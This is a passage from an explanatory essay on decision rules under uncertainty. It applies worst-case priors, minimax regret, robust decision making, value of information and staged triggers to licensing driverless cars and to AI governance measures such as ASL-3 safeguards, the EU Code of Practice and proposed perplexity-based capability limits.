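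Software updates require further assumptions. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version then needs about 19 million miles without a death. If she is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. This is more than the old version needed, because she started with 90% confidence that the old version had met its goal and has no equally strong belief about the new one. Past a certain point, a longer record for the old version also increases the new version's requirement, because the worst prior then puts more weight on the possibility that the old version was excellent and the update made it worse.

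### How caution can produce optimism

The worst prior depends on the question, and using the wrong one gives results that are too favourable. Suppose the assessor wants a cautious estimate of the car's expected death rate, rather than her confidence that the rate is below the human one. The worst prior again consists of a good car and a bad car, but the bad car now has the death rate that raises the expected rate most. After 100 million clean miles, that death rate is slightly below the human one. If she then uses the same prior to calculate her confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, she gets 100%, because both cars in the prior are safer than human drivers. The correct worst prior gives 96%.

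Zhao and colleagues show that errors of this kind always make the car look safer than the correct worst-case prior would. Winkler and colleagues had a similar problem with the newborn's test, where a "conservative" false-positive rate made the illness look less likely. A regulator who asks for conservative inputs should therefore check which way each one moves the final answer.

The model can also make a forecast too optimistic. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that these methods treat the car as a black box with the same accident rate on every mile. Accident rates vary with the weather, the traffic and the type of road, and a developer may do most of its testing where driving is easy. Suppose that only 1% of the 69 million clean miles were in snow. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the death rate in snow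 is 3 in 690,000 miles, about 400 times the average for human drivers, so the clean record would be weak evidence of safety for a city with long winters.

Popov gives each driving condition its own accident rate and treats the share of miles in each condition as uncertain. In his invented examples, the predicted accident rate can be higher after accident-free driving than before it, and higher than conservative Bayesian inference predicts. This could happen, for example, if the car meets difficult conditions more often than expected. If an assessor expected a tenth of the miles to be in rain and half are, a short accident-free record will barely lower her estimate of the accident rate in rain, but her forecast for the average mile will rise.

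Limiting a licence to named conditions, which engineers call the car's operational design domain, removes part of the problem, but the mix of conditions within that domain can still differ between the test and ordinary use. An assessor who uses conservative Bayesian inference to protect against an unjustified prior also needs protection against a model that is too simple.

### Precaution in the governance of AI

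AI developers have also acted on the unfavourable end of their uncertainty. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having determined that the model needed them. The company's policy at the time set capability thresholds, including one for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet determined to be far enough below one.

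Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on the most important tests, and Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the higher level. The ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers, programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous material. More than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, protected the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run it without safeguards.

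This was a much easier decision than the city's. The classifiers needed only moderately more computing power, and customers could still use the model, though some legitimate questions were blocked. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and it wanted practice with them before a later model made them necessary. Even a small chance of grave harm justifies a precaution that has minor drawbacks and can be reversed, so someone minimising expected loss would probably have done the same.

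The EU's Code of Practice names the precautionary principle in a recital, an introductory statement that guides how people read the rules. Companies that sign the Code recognise the principle's importance, particularly when scientific data are too few or too poor for a complete assessment of a systemic risk. The recital's modest practical consequence is that developers should consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks.

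Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code requires developers to set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, usually based on their risk tiers. When they apply the criteria, they must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include capability gains after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and users who get around the safeguards.

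The Code doesn't set a size for the margin, and the choice can change whether a model counts as having reached a tier. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes, was below the eight-hour tier in its template, but the interval extended above it. A developer that used the top of that interval as its margin would treat the model as having reached the tier. A developer that added a flat 25% to the estimate would get 6 hours 40 minutes and treat the model as below the tier. Either developer could call its margin appropriate, so the Code allows acting on the unfavourable end of the interval but doesn't require it.

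The margin matters because Measure 4.2 lets developers proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. If they don't, or can foresee that they soon won't, they have to act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again. Measure 7.2 also requires them to explain to the AI Office what would invalidate their reasons for proceeding and to describe their margins, so the Office can at least compare developers' margins.

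### The costs of refusing and the incentive to look certain

If the city refuses the fleet, it can expect 19 more serious crashes a year than if it grants the licence. The rule does not count this difference, because it compares the 100 crashes that follow a refusal under every prior with the worst that could follow a licence. RAND researchers have modelled the much larger toll of delaying driverless cars across a whole country. A refusal also prevents the driving that would narrow the interval, so the city may never get the evidence that would justify changing its decision.

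The best reply is that the position is meant for irreversible harms, not for cases like the fleet, where the city can count crashes and take the cars off the road if there are too many. Hill notes that irreversible consequences raise the stakes, and for such harms it makes sense to give up some benefit while the evidence improves.

But the reply holds only if waiting is safe. Suppose a government is considering whether to block an AI agent that finds flaws in software, because criminals could use it to attack hospitals and banks. If the government blocks it, criminals may find the same flaws by other means before anyone has repaired them. Both options then have a possible bad outcome that nobody can estimate well, and a rule of precaution doesn't favour either option until somebody compares the two.

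The rule can also be less cautious than minimising expected loss. Suppose a fleet has a 96% chance of a rate ratio below 0.9 and a 4% chance of a rate ratio of 50, from a fault that would disable many cars at once. The top of the 90% interval is below 1, so a city that acts on it grants the licence. The fault alone adds 200 crashes a year to the expected total, so a city that minimises expected loss refuses. A 99% interval would include the fault, which supports Hill's advice to use wider intervals when the stakes are high.

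Developers gain from reporting narrow intervals. With a median rate ratio of 0.5, a developer that claims to know the ratio to slightly better than a factor of two gets a 90% interval of about 0.25 to just under 1, and passes. Another developer that admits its estimate could be off by a factor of five gets 0.1 to 2.5, and fails, even if its cars are just as safe. Minimising expected loss weakens this incentive, because both developers would pass, with mean rate ratios of 0.55 and 0.81.

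Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't remove the incentive either. An assessor who is 90% sure that the developers have met their goal requires 69 million clean miles, but one who is 95% sure requires none, because she already has the necessary confidence. Zhao and colleagues would base the initial figure on what fraction of earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults. Few driverless systems have a long enough record for that. The researchers also warn against judging safety by the number of disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from the car. A company could lower that number by telling its drivers to intervene less often, which would make the tests more dangerous.

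Independent forecasters would have less reason to shrink the interval. A regulator can also correct a developer's intervals using their coverage, the share of its past intervals that contained the true value. Suppose only 60% of a developer's 90% intervals contained the true value. If its errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, its intervals should be nearly twice as wide on that scale. The reported range of 0.25 to 1 then becomes 0.13 to 1.9, and the application fails. The regulator would need several dozen past forecasts with known outcomes to measure coverage well enough for this, and a new developer won't have them.

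## Choosing what holds up across the range

A regulator who can't check a developer's past forecasts may have several forecasts for one fleet and no accepted way to choose between them. Suppose the company's consultants put the median rate ratio at 0.3 and the city's engineers put it at 0.8. Averaging the two requires weights, which the parties will dispute for the same reasons they dispute the forecasts. Acting on the higher one lets the most pessimistic adviser decide. The city could instead choose an option that turns out tolerably well whichever forecast is right, rather than the best option under any one of them.

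Regret is the usual way to make "tolerably well" precise. An option's regret in a given case is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that case would have. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose greatest regret across all the cases considered is smallest. Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, three years before he published his argument for minimising expected loss.

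### A licence for part of the traffic

Checking the two ends of the interval is enough for the fleet, because regret grows steadily as the rate ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. The table gives regret in serious crashes a year.

| Option | Regret if the ratio is 0.1 | Regret if the ratio is 2.5 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| License all traffic | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Refuse | 90 | 0 | 90 |
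| License 37.5% of traffic | 56 | 56 | 56 |

If the city can only grant a full licence or refuse, it refuses under minimax regret. It also refuses under the worst-case rule, which considers only the unfavourable end of the interval and so ignores the 90 crashes that a refusal might fail to prevent. If the top of the interval were 1.8, the greatest regret from a full licence would be 80 crashes, fewer than the 90 from refusing, so the city would grant the licence under minimax regret but still refuse under the worst-case rule.

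The third row comes from letting the city license a share of the traffic, s. Its regret is then 90 × (1 − s) if the fleet is safe and 150 × s if the fleet is dangerous. A larger share lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the greater of the two is smallest when they are equal:

150s = 90(1 − s), so s = 90 / 240 = 37.5%

The economist Charles Manski has argued for this kind of answer for many years. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008), he recommends treating the choice between an existing policy and a new one as a question of how much of each to have. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives a general formula for the new policy's share:

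share = (best case − existing policy) / (best case − worst case)

The best and worst cases are the new policy's, and a higher number means a better result. Counting crashes as negative numbers gives (−10 + 100) / (−10 + 250), or 37.5% again.

Manski illustrates the idea with an invented disease, x-pox, which kills everyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which one, and giving a patient both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment would save either the whole community or nobody, while giving each half a different one would certainly save half. Manski accepts that one can reasonably argue for either course. The case for splitting becomes much stronger if some people will fall ill later, because doctors can learn from the first patients which treatment works and save all the later ones. The city would learn from a partial licence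 in the same way. If the 90% interval narrowed to between 23 and 89 crashes a year, as it might after the trial in the half-page report, all of it would lie below 100 and the licensed share would rise to 100%.

Splitting a population between treatments means treating similar people differently. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, reports that this is controversial when the subjects are people rather than investments. He answers that everyone can have the same chance of each treatment beforehand, as with jury service or random tax audits. A city could choose the first districts for driverless vehicles by lottery.

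A more practical difficulty is that his formula assumes one person's outcome doesn't depend on how others are treated. Because cars share roads, a fleet that makes up 37.5% of traffic may crash at a different rate among impatient human drivers than it would alone, and separating the fleet by district only partly solves this. For some systems, splitting doesn't limit the harm at all. Manski's example is carbon emissions, which affect the whole planet's climate wherever they occur. Similarly, if a developer releases an AI agent to a third of its customers and one of them can use it to start a pandemic, the customers without it are in just as much danger.

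Minimax regret is also awkward because adding an option that the city doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose the city can either refuse or license half the traffic. A half licence leads to 55 crashes if the ratio is 0.1 and 175 if it is 2.5, so its greatest regret is 75. The greatest regret from refusing is only 45, because the half licence would prevent at most 45 crashes, so the city refuses. Then the company applies for a full licence as well. A full licence could prevent 90 crashes, which raises the greatest regret from refusing to 90, while the figure for the half licence stays at 75. The city now grants the half licence, which it would have refused if the company hadn't also applied for a full one.

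A defender of the rule can reply that the full licence was always relevant, because it shows how many crashes a refusal might fail to prevent. That reply is fair if the city could have granted the full licence. The city can avoid the problem by drawing up the list of options itself before the company applies. If the list includes every share from none to all, no request for a particular share can change the result.

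### Running every option through many futures

Minimax regret is easy to calculate for one unknown and a short list of options. Robust decision making, a method long used at RAND, is for decisions with many unknowns. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to planning around a best estimate of the future. Analysts often use the same models a forecaster would, but they run them under a great many different assumptions to see where each plan fails.

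The fleet can show the steps.

1. List the options. The city starts with refusing the licence and granting it in full.
2. Run each option through many futures, where a future is one combination of assumptions. Here the rate ratio varies from 0.1 to 2.5. The city also considers that cheap rides might tempt people who now walk or take the bus, so it lets total travel grow by anything from nothing to a half. With a full licence, serious crashes per year are 100 × rate ratio × (1 + growth in travel).
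3. Find the conditions in which each option fails. If travel stays the same, a full licence adds crashes only when the rate ratio is above 1. If travel grows by half, it does so whenever the ratio is above 0.67. A fleet with a ratio of 0.8 prevents 20 crashes in the first case and adds 20 in the second.
4. Revise the options and run them again. A charge on each trip that held growth to 10% would move the point of failure from 0.67 back up to 0.91.

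The city can do this on paper with two unknowns, but with a dozen it would use a computer to simulate thousands of possible futures and search for conditions that the failures have in common.

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the aim is better decisions rather than better predictions, and that seeking predictions can be dangerous. But the exercise is just as useful to people who like predictions. The half-page report's average of 81 crashes was calculated with travel unchanged. If travel grows by half, the average is 121, and a city that minimises expected loss should refuse the licence too.

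The parties can assign probabilities at the end, once they know what the decision depends on. Under the city's forecast, the average exceeds 100 crashes if travel grows by more than about a quarter. People who could never agree on a full set of probabilities may well agree on whether travel will grow that much.

### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known use of this approach for autonomous systems is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They asked how safe driverless cars should be before American consumers could use them. One policy would allow the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver. Two stricter policies would require the cars to be 75% or 90% safer.

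Kalra and Groves (2017) describe their model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user supplies assumptions about how much Americans would drive without driverless cars, how the safety of ordinary cars would change, and when and how widely people would adopt driverless ones. The user also sets how safe driverless cars are at first, how they improve, whether older ones can be upgraded, and how much extra travel they cause. The model then calculates annual road deaths with and without driverless cars, but it doesn't predict which assumptions will turn out to be true.

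Kalra and Groves tested the policies in 500 simulated futures. Over about 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all of them. Over about 30 years, it saved more in every one, often by more than half a million lives, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017). The report's abstract makes a slightly weaker claim, that waiting led at best to a comparable number of deaths.

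RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of the futures.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars first on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than people | Nearly perfect |
| Driverless cars reach 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early case, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. In the late case, people adopt the cars faster because they are better from the start, but the faster adoption doesn't make up for the lost twenty years.

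Much of the result follows from the set-up. A car that is 10% safer than a human driver saves lives from its first day, unless it also makes people travel more, so a policy that keeps it off the road starts with more deaths. Waiting could make up for those deaths only if the cars improved quickly without being in wide use. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible because they expected the software to learn mainly from miles on public roads.

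They also assumed that regulators know how safe a car is when they release it, so none of the three policies, as defined, can let a dangerous car onto the road by mistake. The city could make that mistake, because its fleet looks more than 10% safer on both the median and the mean but still has a 24% chance of being more dangerous than human drivers. A road test could not settle the matter either. If only deaths are counted, a fleet that really was 10% safer than human drivers would have to cover roughly 22 billion miles to show, at 95% confidence, that it was safer at all, which would take more than a century at Waymo's present pace. Kalra acknowledged in RAND's article that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. The report is therefore good evidence against demanding near-perfection from cars already known to be safer than people, but much weaker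 evidence for releasing cars whose safety is in doubt.

The model also has no separate input for a public backlash. Kalra thought that a crash by even a fairly safe driverless car could halt the industry, possibly causing the greatest loss of life. Partly for this reason, the report suggested that a standard between "just better" and "nearly perfect" might save the most lives. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless cars. It stated that neither he nor the companies had influenced the work.

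Nine years later, self-driving cars have improved faster than in RAND's early-release example but spread more slowly. Waymo estimates that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, already above the 90% that the example reaches in 2035. For crashes with any injury, the company's figure is 82%, or 841 fewer crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the roughly three trillion miles driven in the United States.

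So at least one company has made rapid progress without widespread use. Kalra and Groves thought this condition implausible, and it is the one in which waiting would have done the least harm. This doesn't vindicate a policy of waiting, because Waymo drove most of those miles carrying paying passengers, and a rule that kept driverless cars from the public until they were 90% safer might well have forbidden the service. Waymo's experience suggests that much of the learning can come from a small fleet on public roads, which weakens the argument for releasing barely better cars everywhere at once.

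### Preparing for advanced AI at any date

Experts also disagree too widely about when much more capable AI will arrive for planners to rely on one forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put its arrival in the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

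Many people argue that governments should plan for AGI to arrive early because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. If AGI comes in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will still have testing laboratories and trained staff. Sarma and colleagues take the argument seriously but think it can justify almost any amount of precaution. Rules written too early can favour large companies over small ones, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can measure how many inventions are lost as a result.

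Their answer is to sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Governments should invest now in technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination, because these are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives early, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. Governments that adopt such policies should state which arrival date they are assuming and revisit that assumption as evidence comes in. Better forecasts are still worth paying for, mainly because officials can use them to decide when to revisit it.

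This is sensible advice for a ministry with no AI specialists, but it doesn't settle the hardest questions. People disagree most about strict safety requirements, which are among the policies that depend on the date. For security against dangerous capabilities, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building testing facilities too early. That may well be right, but the argument relies on the unfavourable end of the range.

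Even investments meant to be useful whenever AGI arrives are less useful if it arrives very soon. The report warns that many may not mature in time if AGI arrives between 2026 and 2029. It also notes that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. But in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, he and his fellow forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, a five-year programme to train government evaluators will produce its first graduates too late, and hiring the few people who already have the skills matters much more.

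In a second RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to rivalry between states. They argue against an all-out race to build AGI, which governments might enter because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, they propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, without trying to win the race or slow it.

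Putting resilience ahead of speed holds up well across the possible dates for AGI, but a government that did so could regret it badly if the first country to build AGI gained a decisive advantage. Good defences would reduce that regret, though nobody can say how much they would help against weapons that don't yet exist.

### Probabilities that nobody states

People usually choose this approach because they don't trust anyone's probabilities. Critics answer that these people still use probabilities when they decide which cases to consider, and that it would be better to use them openly. Any case left off the list has no influence on the decision, and under minimax regret an extreme case on the list can determine the decision, however improbable that case is.

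For the fleet, the 37.5% share came from using the 90% credible interval as the range. Other intervals from the same forecast give very different shares.

| Interval taken as the range | Lowest and highest rate ratio | Share of traffic licensed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.26 to 0.97 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.14 to 1.75 | 53% |
| 90% | 0.1 to 2.5 | 37.5% |
| 95% | 0.07 to 3.4 | 28% |
| 99% | 0.04 to 6.2 | 16% |

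The city can't avoid this by discarding the forecast, because someone would then have to choose the ends of the range another way. RAND's studies also rely on this kind of judgement. Kalra and Groves gave rapid improvement without wide use a low probability when they called it implausible, and events have since contradicted them. Sarma and colleagues want planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, and deciding which scenarios are plausible also requires a judgement about probability.

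The critics are right that choosing the cases takes judgement, but it takes less than a full forecast does. The consultants and the engineers may agree that ratios of 0.1 and 2.5 both deserve attention while disagreeing about which is likelier. Outsiders can also easily check a list of cases and ask for a missing one. An analyst can report how the recommendation changes as the list grows, as the table does. If the best option stays the same, the parties don't need to discuss which case is likelier. When it changes as much as it does here, they do, and the minimax regret share should be given little weight by itself.

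### The price of a hedge

A partial licence is never the best option in hindsight. If the fleet's rate ratio is 0.5, the median forecast, licensing 37.5% of the traffic prevents 19 crashes a year, while a full licence would prevent 50. If the fleet is dangerous, refusing the licence would have been better. Averaged over the city's whole forecast, the partial licence leads to 93 serious crashes a year and the full licence to 81. Those 12 extra crashes a year are a lot to accept in exchange for limiting the worst mistake the city could make.

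People similarly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, because a large loss would hurt them disproportionately. If the city is hedging for that reason, it has a good reason and doesn't have to give up its forecast, because it can include the disproportionate harm in an expected-loss calculation. Suppose again that the harm grows with the square of the number of crashes. Under the same forecast, the city minimises its expected loss by licensing 18% of the traffic. Manski makes the general point that a planner who uses probabilities may also divide a population between two policies if harm grows faster than the size of the loss.

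A partial licence is harder to justify as a hedge when each crash counts the same and the city trusts its forecast even roughly. If the mean rate ratio is below 1, every additional car lowers the expected number of crashes, so the city should license them all. If the mean is exactly 1, every share gives the same expected number of crashes, and only then does a partial licence do as well as any other choice. Minimax regret gives a different answer because it assumes that the city has no mean worth using. That assumption is reasonable in a dispute over when AGI will arrive, but it fits poorly with a fleet that has several years of crash records, even if the interval around its rate ratio is still wide.

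## Starting small and fixing triggers in advance

A licence for 37.5% of the traffic leads to 12 extra crashes in the city every year that the share stays at that level. A partial licence makes more sense as a first step. Under the fourth position, the city treats the licence as a series of decisions. It commits in advance to a response to each possible crash count, then lets some cars onto the road and counts their crashes. The counts that would change the licence are called triggers.

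### What the city would pay to know

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. The largest it can be for the fleet is the value of learning the true rate ratio, *r*. With L(a, r) again standing for the loss from option *a*,

value of information = min E[L(a, r)] − E[min L(a, r)]

The first term is the average loss from the best decision the city can make now, which is 81 crashes a year with a full licence. The second is the average loss if the city learns *r* before choosing. If the fleet is safer than human drivers, which has a 76% chance, the city licenses it and has an average of 42 crashes a year. Otherwise the city refuses and has 100. The average is then 0.76 × 42 + 0.24 × 100 = 56 crashes, so knowing the ratio would save about 25 a year compared with licensing now. That is more than the 19 a year that licensing now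 is expected to save compared with refusing.

The first section compared the city's forecast with two others. The same calculation gives 0.4 crashes a year for the forecast of 0.02 to 0.5 and 5 crashes a year for the forecast of 0.8 to 1.25, so research on either would be worth far less than research on the city's.

### A year on a tenth of the roads

The city can't learn the ratio exactly, but it can estimate it. Suppose it licenses the fleet for a tenth of the traffic for one year, on roads where human drivers would cause 10 serious crashes. A gamma prior keeps the update simple. The one with the same mean as the city's forecast (0.81) and the same variance (1.05) has a = 0.62 and b = 0.77. After *k* crashes, the posterior mean is

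(0.62 + k) / (0.77 + 10)

| Serious crashes in the pilot | Mean rate ratio | 90% credible interval | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.67 | The licence widens |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.55 to 1.53 | The licence widens |
| 11 | 1.08 | 0.62 to 1.65 | It does not |
| 12 | 1.17 | 0.69 to 1.76 | It does not |

A city that minimises expected loss should therefore set its trigger at 11 crashes. Under the city's original forecast, a pilot with this trigger would prevent about 24 of the 25 crashes a year that the city could prevent with perfect knowledge. Eleven crashes seem too few to decide about a whole city's traffic, and with 10 or 11 the interval still extends well past 1 on both sides. But the pilot leads to the wrong decision mostly when the true ratio is close to 1, and then the mistake does little harm.

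A full licence would prevent an expected 17 more crashes than the pilot during that year. The pilot makes up this difference within about nine months of the wider decision.

### Steps that are hard to undo

Instead of running the pilot, the city could license all the traffic for a year, count the crashes, and withdraw the licence if the fleet turned out to be dangerous.

| Plan | Expected crashes prevented over ten years |
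|---|---|
| License all traffic permanently | 190 |
| Run the pilot for a year, then follow the trigger | 390 |
| License all traffic for a year, then keep or withdraw the licence | 420 |

The full-scale trial is better because it prevents more crashes in its first year and produces evidence ten times as fast. Learning is therefore a good reason to review a licence, but it isn't enough reason to start small. Starting small makes sense when a full licence is hard to withdraw. After a year, the bus companies may have closed and residents may have sold their cars. Each further year it took to withdraw a dangerous fleet would add 25 crashes to the expected total (a 24% chance of 104 extra crashes). The pilot is better if withdrawing the full fleet would take more than about 14 months.

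This is a case of a general result that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, published in 1974. They considered choices such as flooding a valley for a dam, where the developer may later learn that the valley was worth more than the electricity. Planners who base the decision only on the average future benefit will build too readily, because they ignore that they could still flood the valley next year but couldn't restore it once flooded. An irreversible step gives up the chance to use what one learns later. Economists call the value of keeping that chance option value, and planners should count it even if they don't mind risk.

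Granting the fleet a permanent licence gives up the chance to prevent 24 crashes a year by acting on the pilot's evidence. There is no such loss if nothing can be learned or if the licence is easy to withdraw.

The argument applies to any step that is hard to reverse, though it is often used to support waiting. If the company would leave for good after a refusal, refusing is also irreversible. If evidence comes only from driving, a city that does nothing keeps its options open but never learns which one to choose. The distinction is especially clear for AI developers, who can withdraw a model they run on their own computers but can't take back weights they have published.

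### Permits in stages and if-then commitments

California licenses driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (use by the public). Companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The department can suspend permits, as it did with the driverless-taxi company Cruise in 2023. Revised rules it proposed in 2025 would add milder steps, such as limiting the number of cars or keeping them off the road in certain weather.

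The 2025 proposal would require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about one serious crash per 4.7 million miles, so they would have about a 1% chance of one in 50,000 miles. Testing over that distance can reveal that a car drives badly, but it is too short to show whether the car is safer than human drivers, so officials have to judge that from the company's other evidence.

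AI developers have adopted a similar idea called if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky described in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before going further. People who disagree about when that capability will arrive can still agree on the commitment, because it requires little of the developer until the capability appears. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under a policy of this kind.

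Developers have started applying conditions to training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That wait is about a tenth of METR's 131-day doubling time, so it leaves time for some tests but hardly enough to build a new safeguard.

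A trigger can also adjust how much authority a system has. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models an organisation that acts on a weighted average of an AI's recommendation and that of a process it already trusts, raising or lowering the AI's weight as evidence comes in. In Dixon's simulations, which scored policies by an objective he designed himself, this policy did better than five simpler ones when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the quality stayed poor, a simple rule that pulled decisions back towards the trusted process did best. That fits the arithmetic for the fleet, since flexibility is worth little when there is nothing new to learn.

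### Setting a trigger on a noisy measure

Any trigger based on a noisy measure will sometimes stop a safe system (a false alarm) and sometimes let a dangerous one through (a miss). The table shows both errors for the pilot, treating a fleet with a true rate ratio of 0.5 as safe and one with a ratio of 1.5 as dangerous.

| Crashes that stop the licence from widening | Chance of stopping the safe fleet | Chance of missing the dangerous fleet |
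|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 38% | 0.3% |
| 8 or more | 13% | 2% |
| 11 or more | 1.4% | 12% |
| 14 or more | 0.07% | 36% |

Moving the trigger makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely, so the right setting depends on how bad each mistake is. A city that considers an added crash twice as bad as a failure to prevent one should lower the trigger from 11 to 10, or to 8 if it considers an added crash ten times as bad. To make both mistakes less likely, the city needs more data, which it can get by running a longer pilot or by counting minor crashes too.

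The city should also watch the count during the year. A fleet with a ratio of 2.5 would reach its eleventh crash after about five months on average, and the city would have no reason to let it keep operating for the rest of the year.

Speed of response matters more for AI, because the system being measured improves while the regulator prepares. Suppose a government wants new safeguards ready before AI agents reach a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. The safeguards take nine months to build and evaluators test new models every three months, so the trigger has to go off a year ahead:

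trigger = 40 hours / 2^(360 days / 131 days) ≈ 6 hours

If METR's horizons might be too low by a factor of 2.3, the trigger should be 2.6 hours. If progress is twice as fast as METR's trend, the first calculation gives a trigger of 53 minutes. That is well below the horizon of every model in the earlier table of METR's results, so the time to start was more than a year ago.

When progress is fast, a trigger that only starts the preparations is close to useless. The government can build the safeguards before the trigger goes off, or require developers to stop at the trigger until the safeguards are ready. Stopping keeps their models at a known level of capability but doesn't affect developers elsewhere.

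### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a trigger of this second kind. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits to how capable their models may become, and stay below each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rest on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester shows the model a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

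log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower value means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but he doesn't know what they will be.

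Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and they want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But the post does not yet set a trigger. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it gives no value for that limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty.

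Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has kept working as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also gives some early warning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, refers to the same measure as pretraining loss and calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training.

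Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in an article of 4 December. He welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures for this.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
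|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

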